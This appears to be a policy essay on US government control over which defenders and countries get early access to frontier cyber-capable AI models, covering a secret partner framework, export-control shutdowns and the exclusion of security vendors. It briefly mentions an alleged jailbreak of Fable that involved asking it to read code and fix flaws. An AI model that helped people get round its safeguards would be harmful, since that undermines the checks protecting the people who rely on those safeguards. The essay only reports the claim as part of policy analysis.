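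Alliances partly explain which countries were on the list. Eight of the 14 reported countries belong to NATO, and Australia, Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States. New Zealand is in the Five Eyes. India and Switzerland are not US allies, so an alliance was not required. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a looser description, countries "friendly to the U.S." Britain's experience in June showed that friendly countries were not guaranteed access either.

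A country's need for defense explains the least about which countries got access. In April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was excited for allied governments to use the technology to defend Ukraine and Taiwan, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*. Neither was on the list of 14 countries, nor was any country in Africa or Latin America, although the list was incomplete.

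Anthropic measures need by how many people an attack on a member could affect, which is 100 million for a typical new member. This works against small states, because most countries have fewer people than that, however badly they need help. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) describes OpenAI's $1 billion support scheme as global. The scheme gives priority to defenders with few resources, which is closer to a test of need, but OpenAI announced it only in September and meant the money to last six months.

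Some governments want a say in the rules as well as access. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that strategic partners should take part in the process and apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The European Commission has proposed a law that would sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance and require government agencies to use the higher levels for sensitive work. According to Lawfare, the reasoning is that a provider subject to US law has to obey US orders.

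Poorer countries are more likely to turn to open-weight models, which no foreign company or government can switch off once downloaded. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that restricting the best closed models will encourage this, and that China may gain influence as a result. Even Singapore, a rich country, already builds its national AI programme on Alibaba's Qwen.

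## The case for letting government security agencies choose

Foreign governments' access to Anthropic's strongest models depended largely on US approval. In June 2026 the Trump administration also began to influence which American companies could use new models before the public could. There is a good case for giving security agencies that power, but a weaker one for the system the administration built, in which White House offices have done much of the work and the rules are secret.

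### What agencies know that developers don't

In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI warned that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water operators. They had kept access to some victims for at least five years, and the agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. A developer choosing early users for a model would probably put a mid-sized water company near the bottom of its list. An agency that knew hackers were already inside that company would have good reason to move it to the top, but might not be able to tell the developer why. So secret information can help rank honest applicants as well as catch dishonest ones, at least when it concerns a specific threat.

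Agencies can also see across sectors. Banks mostly hear about attacks on other banks, while CISA also gets reports from hospitals, pipeline operators and city governments. It is better placed to notice when they all use the same remote-access program, made by a small company that AI developers would probably not think to include in early access.

Governments have more reason than companies to consider some kinds of harm. If a developer denied a hospital early access and criminals then shut the hospital down, the harm would fall on the patients, the hospital and the ambulance service, and hardly any of it on the developer. But voters might well blame the government. Congress can cut an agency's budget or change its powers, and the president can dismiss its director, but neither can replace the head of an AI company.

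Some critics of the government's actions accept part of this argument. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic protests against the government's treatment of two of its models but says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, one of the administration's harshest critics, concedes that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

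### What the June order provides

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that lobbying cut the government's review period for each model under Executive Order 14409 from 90 days to 30. The final text published by the White House gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days to set up the system.

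The agencies first had to develop a classified way of testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached that threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Keeping the tests secret is sensible, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. But the threshold is secret too, and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". An article in Tech Policy Press suggested keeping the tests classified but publishing a rougher screen, so that developers would at least know whether the review applied to them.

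Under the second part of the system, a developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner itself. The law scholar J. Benton Heath points out in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, not before public release, as many press reports said. The order sets no date by which anyone else must have it. On Heath's reading, the order lets the government and a developer agree to keep a model within a small circle indefinitely, though it doesn't require them to.

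The order's only clause on eligibility says developers may "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners", who will have early access "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". This purpose is the nearest thing to a criterion, and a browser maker, a bank, a water company and a security firm could all claim to meet it. The order names the official who decides whether a model is covered, but it doesn't specify which official selects partners or what happens if the developer and the government disagree.

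A separate clause requires CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals get security tools, but nothing connects that duty to the selection of trusted partners. A rural hospital therefore has no assurance that CISA can get it onto the list.

The order disclaims any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. It also includes a standard clause that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a defender that the government rejects can't use the order to demand a reason.

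### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, export-control law, which lets the government restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. The government can also treat sharing the technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export, so a directive on exports could cover Anthropic's own foreign employees.

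Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, which the company had presented as a safer version of Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American defenders.

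According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Officials had described a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that essentially involved asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, known flaws, and found that other public models could spot them without a jailbreak.

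Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it wasn't alone in doubting the evidence. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, and found no risks beyond those of other public models. Perhaps the government knew something that Stamos did not, but relying on secret knowledge is difficult because outsiders can't tell whether an agency has it.

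On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Chatham House noted that all of them were American. Fable, which had stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. Restoring only the model with weaker safeguards makes some sense as a way of choosing users, since officials could vet a short list of defenders but not the general public, though it looks backwards as a way of reducing risk.

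Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to Lutnick's letter as described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department could bring back the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic therefore had a strong incentive to go along with later requests, even ones it was legally free to refuse.

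### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which advises the president on cyber policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

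OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month. It thought it might have to stagger the release, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company did not expect the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 partners. OpenAI did not name the partners.

OpenAI complied but objected in public, writing that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others. It complied because it thought this was the best route to a wide release within weeks. The administration reportedly did clear a broad launch on 8 July, so the chosen customers' head start was short and the harm to everyone else was limited. But the short delay doesn't resolve the objection raised by Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of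 Congress. In a statement that O'Brien quotes, she complained that appointees in Washington were deciding "who's in and who's out" with no law, process or oversight.

### Who approved the partners?

CNBC reported in mid-July 2026 that the administration was now dictating which companies could use new models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*). The article relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, one of whom said the government would have to explicitly approve each partner selected for future releases. According to the report, the White House would control access through Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for software flaws.

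A White House official denied that the administration approves AI releases. The official said that meetings and testing were voluntary and that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

Government records that came to light in October fit the sources' account better than the denial. In a lawsuit over the framework, the government had to list the documents it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a blog's account of that list, describes 28 of the 30 records as messages telling AI companies which trusted partners were "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The first message is dated 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview began, and the last 17 September. According to the list, the partners' names came from confidential customer lists that AI companies had given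 ONCD.

It seems that developers propose customers and the government clears them. This is the joint selection the order described, with the government holding a veto. The number of customers it has refused, if any, is unknown.

Starting from customer lists also weakens the best argument for involving the agencies, because a water company that CISA knows to be in danger may not be a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic. If officials only approve or remove names, they can keep out a suspicious applicant, but they can't correct a developer's tendency to favour large customers. They may sometimes add names, though nothing in the description of the records indicates that they do.

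### The framework

At the end of July, the administration finished the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", which the order had called for. By then the administration had been clearing partners for five weeks.

Most of what the public knows about the White House's AI framework comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework calls for storing the models in high-security environments and logging in detail who uses them. Various officials take part in the review, so no single office is responsible for it. The order required rules on confidentiality and on protecting developers' intellectual property while the government has a model. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) predicted that the framework would specify which trusted partners would have early access too.

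OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to The Next Web. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff also joined meetings about it. Companies that the White House did not invite could not learn what it contained. Fortune (2026) found smaller AI developers unhappy that they could not find out which models the framework covered or which organisations were on the partner list. In October Conner was still asking whether the framework allowed developers to share models with foreign governments.

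Defenders were no better informed. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership of the trusted partner programme possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but there were no published criteria for joining. The law firm A&O Shearman noticed soon after the order came out that it contained none, and advised companies to approach the relevant agencies "proactively". A large bank can pay lawyers to do this, but a rural hospital may not know that the list exists. Companies that had spent the spring lobbying Anthropic for access now had reason to lobby Washington as well.

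Government selection is less open than the private selection it partly replaced. Applicants to the developers' own programmes can at least read most of the rules.

### Which agency is fit to choose?

Judged by its role, CISA is the best candidate. It defends civilian networks, works with hospitals and utilities every day, and has no spying mission that would give it a reason to leave flaws unfixed. But CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025, and it got full access to Mythos Preview about two months after Anthropic's corporate partners did. During those months, Cisco and CrowdStrike could learn how the model worked in practice but CISA could not, which left it poorly placed to judge who would use the model well. Under the order, CISA helps design the system and advises on which models it covers, but another agency decides.

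That agency is the NSA, which probably knows more than any other part of the government about finding and exploiting flaws. It also benefits when some flaws stay unpatched. According to press reports, the NSA used a flaw in Windows for more than five years before telling Microsoft. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. Hackers whom the US government linked to North Korea built it into WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

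The same conflict could affect early access. Suppose the NSA is reading a foreign ministry's messages through a flaw in a popular browser. If the browser's maker gets a powerful model, it may find and fix the flaw, and the NSA would lose its source. The agency would therefore have a reason to want that company to get access later. It might also use the government's 30 days with each new model to find new flaws before the companies that could fix them have the model. The section of the order that creates this period does not require the government to report what it finds. Such use is plausible, since Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries.

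The NSA faces some checks. Under rules the White House published in 2017, a committee of agencies decides whether the government should disclose a newly discovered flaw or keep it secret, although the NSA runs the committee's secretariat. The NSA also discloses some flaws, and in January 2020 it publicly took credit for telling Microsoft about a serious one in Windows. There is no public evidence that it has ever stopped a defender from getting a model so that a flaw would stay hidden, but the secrecy around the partner list would make that very hard to discover.

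Neither CISA nor the NSA appears to have been the main contact for developers. ONCD and the science office asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, ONCD received the customer lists, and the Commerce Department switched off Anthropic's models. CISA and the NSA may have advised all three, but the public record doesn't show how much. Expertise is a reason to let CISA and the NSA choose, but it is a much weaker reason to let White House offices choose unless they can show that they followed the agencies' advice.

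### No statute and nowhere to appeal

The order cites only the president's general authority, and no statute about AI. Heath argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a compulsory licensing system this way, and that courts would have quickly stopped one that lacked plausible backing from Congress. Calling the system voluntary avoids this legal problem.

Critics reply that the arrangement was voluntary in name only. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the order had created an involuntary system of preapproval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress came to much the same conclusion. Conner argues that OpenAI had just watched the government shut down its main rival's best models, so it could hardly treat a White House request as optional.

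This is persuasive but not proof. OpenAI may also have wanted the government's help in building a repeatable process, which it gave as one of its reasons. But the administration clearly had the power to compel a developer that refused. Congress passed export-control laws to restrict technology that might help foreign adversaries. Threatening to use those controls to influence which American hospital or bank gets a model first would stretch that authority a long way.

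A defender left off the list has almost no recourse, because the order gives it no rights to enforce. The government can say the developer made the choice, and the developer can say it followed the government's wishes. A developer facing export controls isn't much better off. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies in court, although a company can still argue that the government violated the Constitution.

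Courts can act when there is a formal decision to challenge. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge found other government actions against Anthropic, including the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, "illegal and baseless". A hospital not named in an email between ONCD and OpenAI has no such decision to challenge, and probably doesn't know the email exists.

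### Does joint control serve insiders?

Heath sees the order as the work of a "chokepoint state", not as the government finally regulating a reluctant industry. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman used the term "chokepoint effect" for the power some states have because they can cut others off from an essential part of an economic or information network, such as the systems banks use to send money. Heath argues that the second Trump administration increasingly governs through such points of control, using them to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules.

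The government and the leading AI developers could both have reason to negotiate access to the best models privately rather than have it set by statute. The government would gain control over who uses the technology without having to pass a law. The developers would help write the rules and could present themselves as responsible partners of the state while smaller competitors struggle to catch up. Those left out of the negotiations would lose, including smaller developers and defenders who are not important customers of any developer.

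Some later evidence supports Heath, who wrote soon after the order came out. The three largest developers commented on the draft framework while others could not read it, and the partner names came from developers' own customer lists.

But the system also hurt the leading developers. Anthropic lost two new models for 18 days and had to apologise to its customers. OpenAI had planned an open launch but had to limit it to about 20 customers. A company preparing to go public would normally prefer millions of paying users to a privileged relationship with the White House. Heath's theory explains the selection of partners better than it explains these delays, which benefited none of the affected companies.

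Washington's list will also matter less to defenders if they can get an equally good model from China. On the day of the CNBC report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, responded by warning that if the United States slowed itself down with rules, other countries would ignore them. Many American hospitals and utilities would still hesitate to give a Chinese model access to their systems.

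### The administration's reasons for secrecy, and the lawsuit

The administration answers most objections by saying the system is voluntary. It also says it is consulting "many more" companies than the three that commented on the draft. According to The Next Web, an official acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified but told reporters that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

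There are reasonable arguments for keeping the partners' names secret. An attacker who knew which companies had the strongest model would know whose accounts were worth stealing, and developers have a fair claim to keep their customer lists from competitors. Neither argument justifies hiding the criteria for choosing them. Attackers would learn very little from a rule that, for example, put drinking water utilities ahead of advertising companies.

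Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework and related records in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal documents. On 1 September it sued ONCD, the science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It also asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would take effect before the case ended. Two weeks later it narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the documents naming trusted partners, the terms companies accept when they join Gold Eagle, and the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle.

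The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement reached in September. In a letter of 30 October, ONCD said it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. According to Bot Mutiny, ONCD argued that disclosing them could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and protections for confidential business information and for advice to the president.

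The national security claim is open to question because that exemption protects only properly classified information, and in August an official had described the framework as unclassified. The government can classify a document after someone requests it, but only under stricter conditions. There is also a question about the framework's legal basis. The only record the government identified on this point was a 24 May draft of an executive order on AI security, which it withheld as legal advice and internal discussion. If there is a fuller legal justification, it isn't among the records the government listed.

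As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on whether these grounds were valid. Several senators have also written to the administration for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress. Individual senators can ask for the seven pages, but only a committee with subpoena power could demand them.

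## Political favouritism and the exclusion of security vendors

The US partner list is secret, so outsiders cannot check whether officials have used it to help friends or punish critics. Governments have been more open about excluding security companies, and those cases show what political exclusion looks like. They are hard to judge because governments nearly always cite national security, and officials can have both a real security concern and a political motive.

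### Kaspersky in Washington, 2017 and 2018

Kaspersky Lab, an antivirus company based in Moscow, had a good record as a defender, including investigations of Russian-speaking hackers. *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (Tatel, 2018) describes how the company still lost the US government as a customer. In September 2017 the acting secretary of homeland security told most federal agencies to begin removing its products within 90 days.

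Jeanette Manfra, a department official, later gave Congress the reasons. She said that some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, and that Russian law let the intelligence services demand the company's help and intercept data crossing Russian networks. She also said that antivirus software has such deep access to a computer that anyone who controls it can do serious damage. Another witness said Russia could exploit the software without the company's cooperation.

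The case against Kaspersky therefore rested on its exposure to the Russian state, and the government did not have to show that the company had done anything wrong. In its later complaint, Kaspersky Lab pointed out that department officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that the company had ever helped anyone breach government systems. Much of the public evidence was circumstantial. The company's founder had reportedly studied at a KGB cryptography institute, and six intelligence agency heads told senators they would not install the software on their own computers. In October 2017, newspapers reported a more specific allegation from unnamed officials that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky's software to find NSA files on a contractor's home computer. Kaspersky replied that its software had picked up the files in a routine malware scan and that the company had deleted them.

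The department gave Kaspersky about two months to respond, with a final decision due in mid-December. SecurityWeek reported that Kaspersky thought it should have had that chance before the directive came out. The announcement had already hurt the company's reputation by the time it could respond, although its reply was due before agencies had to start removing its products. In mid-November, before the department had made its final decision, Congress passed a broader ban covering every Kaspersky product and service throughout the federal government.

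Kaspersky argued that the statute was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial. The US Constitution forbids such laws. The government conceded that the statute singled out Kaspersky, so the appeals court had to decide whether the ban was a punishment. Judge Tatel's most important test compares the burden a law imposes with its stated purpose. If the law goes much further than the danger requires, or burdens only one of several similar companies, the stated purpose may be hiding an intent to punish.

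The court found that the government's ban on Kaspersky software was not a pretext. The ban covered only the government's own use, and everyone else could still buy the software. Other security companies also did business in Russia, but Congress could reasonably think Kaspersky's ties were different "in degree and kind". The same law also ordered a review of how agencies removed other suspect products.

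The court's endorsement was limited. It considered the congressional hearings as evidence of what Congress had heard, without deciding whether it was true. It also dismissed Kaspersky's separate challenge to the directive, because cancelling the directive would have achieved nothing while the statute stood. It therefore never ruled on whether the department had treated the company fairly.

### The German warning, 2022

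Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) warned against Kaspersky's antivirus software on 15 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, and advised users to switch to other products. The BSI reasoned that Russia could force a Russian company to attack its customers, or could use the company's systems without its knowledge. It did not claim that either had happened. Kaspersky called the decision political and said the agency had made no technical assessment of its products.

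On 1 April, a court in Cologne refused to block the warning, and a higher court rejected Kaspersky's appeal later that month. German law lets the agency warn the public about security gaps, and the judges accepted that doubts about a maker's reliability could count as a security gap, given how much access antivirus software has.

In August the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk and the magazine *Der Spiegel* published an investigation based on the agency's internal documents. The documents showed officials discussing the political situation and coordinating with the interior ministry. Critics thought the agency had decided to issue a warning and then looked for arguments to support it. The agency had given Kaspersky only a few hours to comment.

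These documents do not prove the warning was wrong. The invasion had changed what Russia might do with a company under its control, and an agency that ignored this would have been doing its job badly. But the documents show the limits of a quick court review, because both rulings came months before the public could read how the agency had reached its decision.

### The American sales ban, 2024

In June 2024 the US Commerce Department went much further than either earlier measure, barring Kaspersky from selling security software to anyone in the United States and from sending updates to existing customers after 29 September. It acted under general rules on technology from countries it classes as foreign adversaries, for much the same reasons given in 2017.

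Kaspersky had a better chance to argue its case this time. The department sent it an initial finding in 2023, and the company replied in writing and offered safeguards, including outside checks on its software. The department published its reasons for considering these insufficient. Kaspersky said the decision was based on the geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns, and it closed its American business.

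The 2024 ban on Kaspersky is harder to defend than the procedure behind it. Judge Tatel upheld the 2017 statute partly because private customers could still choose Kaspersky, and the 2024 ban took that choice away. Russian spies are less likely to target a dentist's office than the Pentagon, but a hostile update sent to a million ordinary computers at once could still do great harm.

### A critic's employer, 2025

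On 9 April 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering officials to revoke Chris Krebs's security clearance and investigate his time in government. Krebs had led CISA in Trump's first term until Trump fired him in November 2020, after he vouched for the security of the election Trump had just lost. In the memorandum, Trump accused Krebs of abusing his office, partly by denying that the election was "rigged and stolen".

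Trump also suspended the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, and named SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. He alleged no fault in its products and gave it no chance to respond first. SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week later.

The damage to SentinelOne was small, but other security companies could see that they might lose access to classified threat information if they employed one of the president's critics.

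### Anthropic as a "supply chain risk"

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

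On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic.

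The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo dated the next business day. Its author, Emil Michael, was negotiating the contract, but Pentagon rules required the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic did not see this reasoning until after it had sued.

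The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. By then the government had dropped its argument that Anthropic could tamper with a model already running on military systems, and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws. It conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Anthropic was different only because officials said they could not trust it. Lin found that they had retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond.

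She also thought the government had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos.

The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security work. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the label, whereas Lin had called the government's record "slim". Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the 2–1 ruling over whether Anthropic fitted the statute's definition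 of a risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, even though Lin ruled the other designation and the wider bans unlawful.

Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own vendors, and the Pentagon has a serious argument for choosing another supplier. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That argument does not explain why a housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army should not use it for accounting. In court,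 the government did not defend the ban on contractors' private dealings.

### Reported instructions in China, 2026

Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using security software from around a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point. It cited unnamed people briefed on the matter, and Beijing had not confirmed the instructions. The authorities were reportedly concerned that the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad.

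This is close to the American argument against Kaspersky. An American security company also has deep access to its customers' computers and must obey its own government's lawful orders. If being subject to foreign law is enough to exclude a vendor, every government can exclude every foreign vendor. An exclusion needs some further basis to count as a judgement about risk rather than part of a trade dispute.

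### Signs of a political exclusion

Tatel's comparison of burden and purpose suggests that a security decision is more likely to be genuine when officials apply a stated rule to similar companies and restrict a company no more than the risk requires. The Anthropic and German cases suggest the same is true when an outside reviewer can examine the evidence and the company has a real chance to reply.

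| Case | Rule applied to like cases | Evidence open to a reviewer | Notice and reply | Remedy fitted to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky, US, 2017 | One company named, with a wider review ordered | Public hearings, but the appeals court did not test the claims | After the announcement, before the department's final decision | Yes, federal use only |
| Kaspersky, Germany, 2022 | General power to warn, one company named | Partly; internal papers became public later | A few hours | Mostly, since it was advice |
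| Kaspersky, US, 2024 | General rules on foreign adversaries | Published reasons | Yes, before the final decision | Doubtful for ordinary users |
| SentinelOne, 2025 | No | None about the company's security | No | No |
| Anthropic, 2026 | For contract terms, but not for the label | Yes, after it sued | Only after the decision | Arguable for military systems, not beyond them |
| China, 2026 (unconfirmed) | Apparently by nationality | None public | None known | Unclear |

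In January Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use. The Pentagon would have been applying a general rule if it had simply refused to buy from Anthropic for rejecting this term. But it labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that this label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

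No single sign is conclusive, because a government facing an urgent threat may have to act before it hears from the company and keep some intelligence secret. In August the appeals court in Washington set a sensible limit on such exceptions in a case about Hesai, a Chinese technology company that the Pentagon had publicly listed as a "Chinese military company". According to Lin, the court found that the Pentagon should first have given Hesai notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, since there was no particular need for urgency. The court still left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon reconsidered, so a company can win on procedure and remain excluded.

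Secrecy can also prevent courts from reviewing a government decision. One of the statutes used against Anthropic appears to bar such review when the government limits disclosure of its decision, although Lawfare argued that the company had several ways around this bar.

In judging whether an exclusion was political, the most weight should go to whether the penalty went far beyond the supposed danger and whether similar companies escaped it. Officials can disguise a political decision with a hearing and a careful memo, but these two signs are harder to hide or explain. On both, the 2017 Kaspersky ban looks like a security decision, even if some of its supporters also enjoyed being tough on Russia. The SentinelOne suspension looks political. The Anthropic case is mixed. A narrow refusal to use Claude in weapons systems could have been a security decision, but the government-wide ban and the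 boycott by contractors look like punishment.

### Favouritism without an announcement

Kaspersky and Anthropic at least knew that the government had excluded them. Officials can add an ally to an early-access list, or leave out a critic, without telling anyone.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress writes that, because the rules are secret, the Trump administration could decide that the Republican National Committee is a "trusted partner" and the Democratic National Committee is not, giving one party an advantage before an election. Nobody has shown that this has happened. Both committees would have a good claim to be defenders, since Russian military intelligence broke into the Democratic committee's systems in 2016 and leaked its emails. The committee with early access could look for flaws in its own network while the other waited.

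If the Republican committee got early access to a model and the Democratic committee did not, a reviewer who saw both decisions would easily spot the favouritism, because the committees do the same work and face similar threats. A published rule that admitted both or neither would largely prevent it. Without such a rule, the Democratic committee might never learn that its rival had the model.

Most favouritism would be harder to recognise, because two security companies are never as alike as two party committees and an official could always cite some difference between them. Lack of trust would be an especially convenient reason to exclude a company, because the June order does not define trust and officials treated Anthropic's public criticism as grounds for distrust. A security company that hopes for early access might reasonably keep quiet about the administration's cyber policy, even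 if officials never exclude anyone.

The law that helped Anthropic would probably do little for a defender left off a partner list. Lin could infer retaliation because Trump and Hegseth had posted their reasons on social media. Her finding that Anthropic deserved a hearing depended on both a public label that damaged its reputation and the loss of its right to compete for government work. A defender quietly left off the list receives no such label, and early access to a private company's model is not a government contract. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that a supplier excluded under the 2018 supply chain law can petition the appeals court within 60 days of receiving notice, but a defender left off the partner list gets no notice.

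Even if a court made the White House release its messages approving partners, they might not show who was left out. To find out whether officials had passed over a critic, a judge would also need the companies' customer lists, and the critic might not be on those either.

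## The case for using critical-infrastructure lists set by law

Officials who pick defenders one by one can favour a friend or pass over a critic. Many governments have already decided, usually for reasons unrelated to AI, which kinds of organisation would harm the public most if they failed. A legislature could prevent favouritism by tying early access to those categories. A water company could then see from the rule that it qualified, and complain if a developer turned it away.

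It would also be hard to accuse the people who wrote the rule of bias, since most were thinking about terrorism or power cuts and did not know about Mythos. But the existing lists are less suitable than they sound, because many are secret, some were set by a president rather than by statute, and none of those described below gives an operator a right to use an AI model.

### How the United States decides what is critical

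After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. The definition is still law, but presidents have chosen by directive which sectors it applies to. The 16 current sectors include energy, water, health care and information technology, but also "commercial facilities", which covers casinos and shopping centres. Congress has required the Department of Homeland Security to review the sectors and recommend changes to the president (DHS, 2023). The list of sectors is public, but there is no list of the organisations in each one.

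Lists of particular assets and companies are much shorter, and the public can't read them. A 2007 law requires Homeland Security to keep a classified list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic for the country or a region. States nominate most of the assets, and officials compare them with thresholds for deaths, economic loss, length of evacuation and harm to national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the list had 1,404 assets in May 2021, 88 of them in the top category. Some states had declined to nominate any because of the cost or a lack of expertise to assess the effects of a failure.

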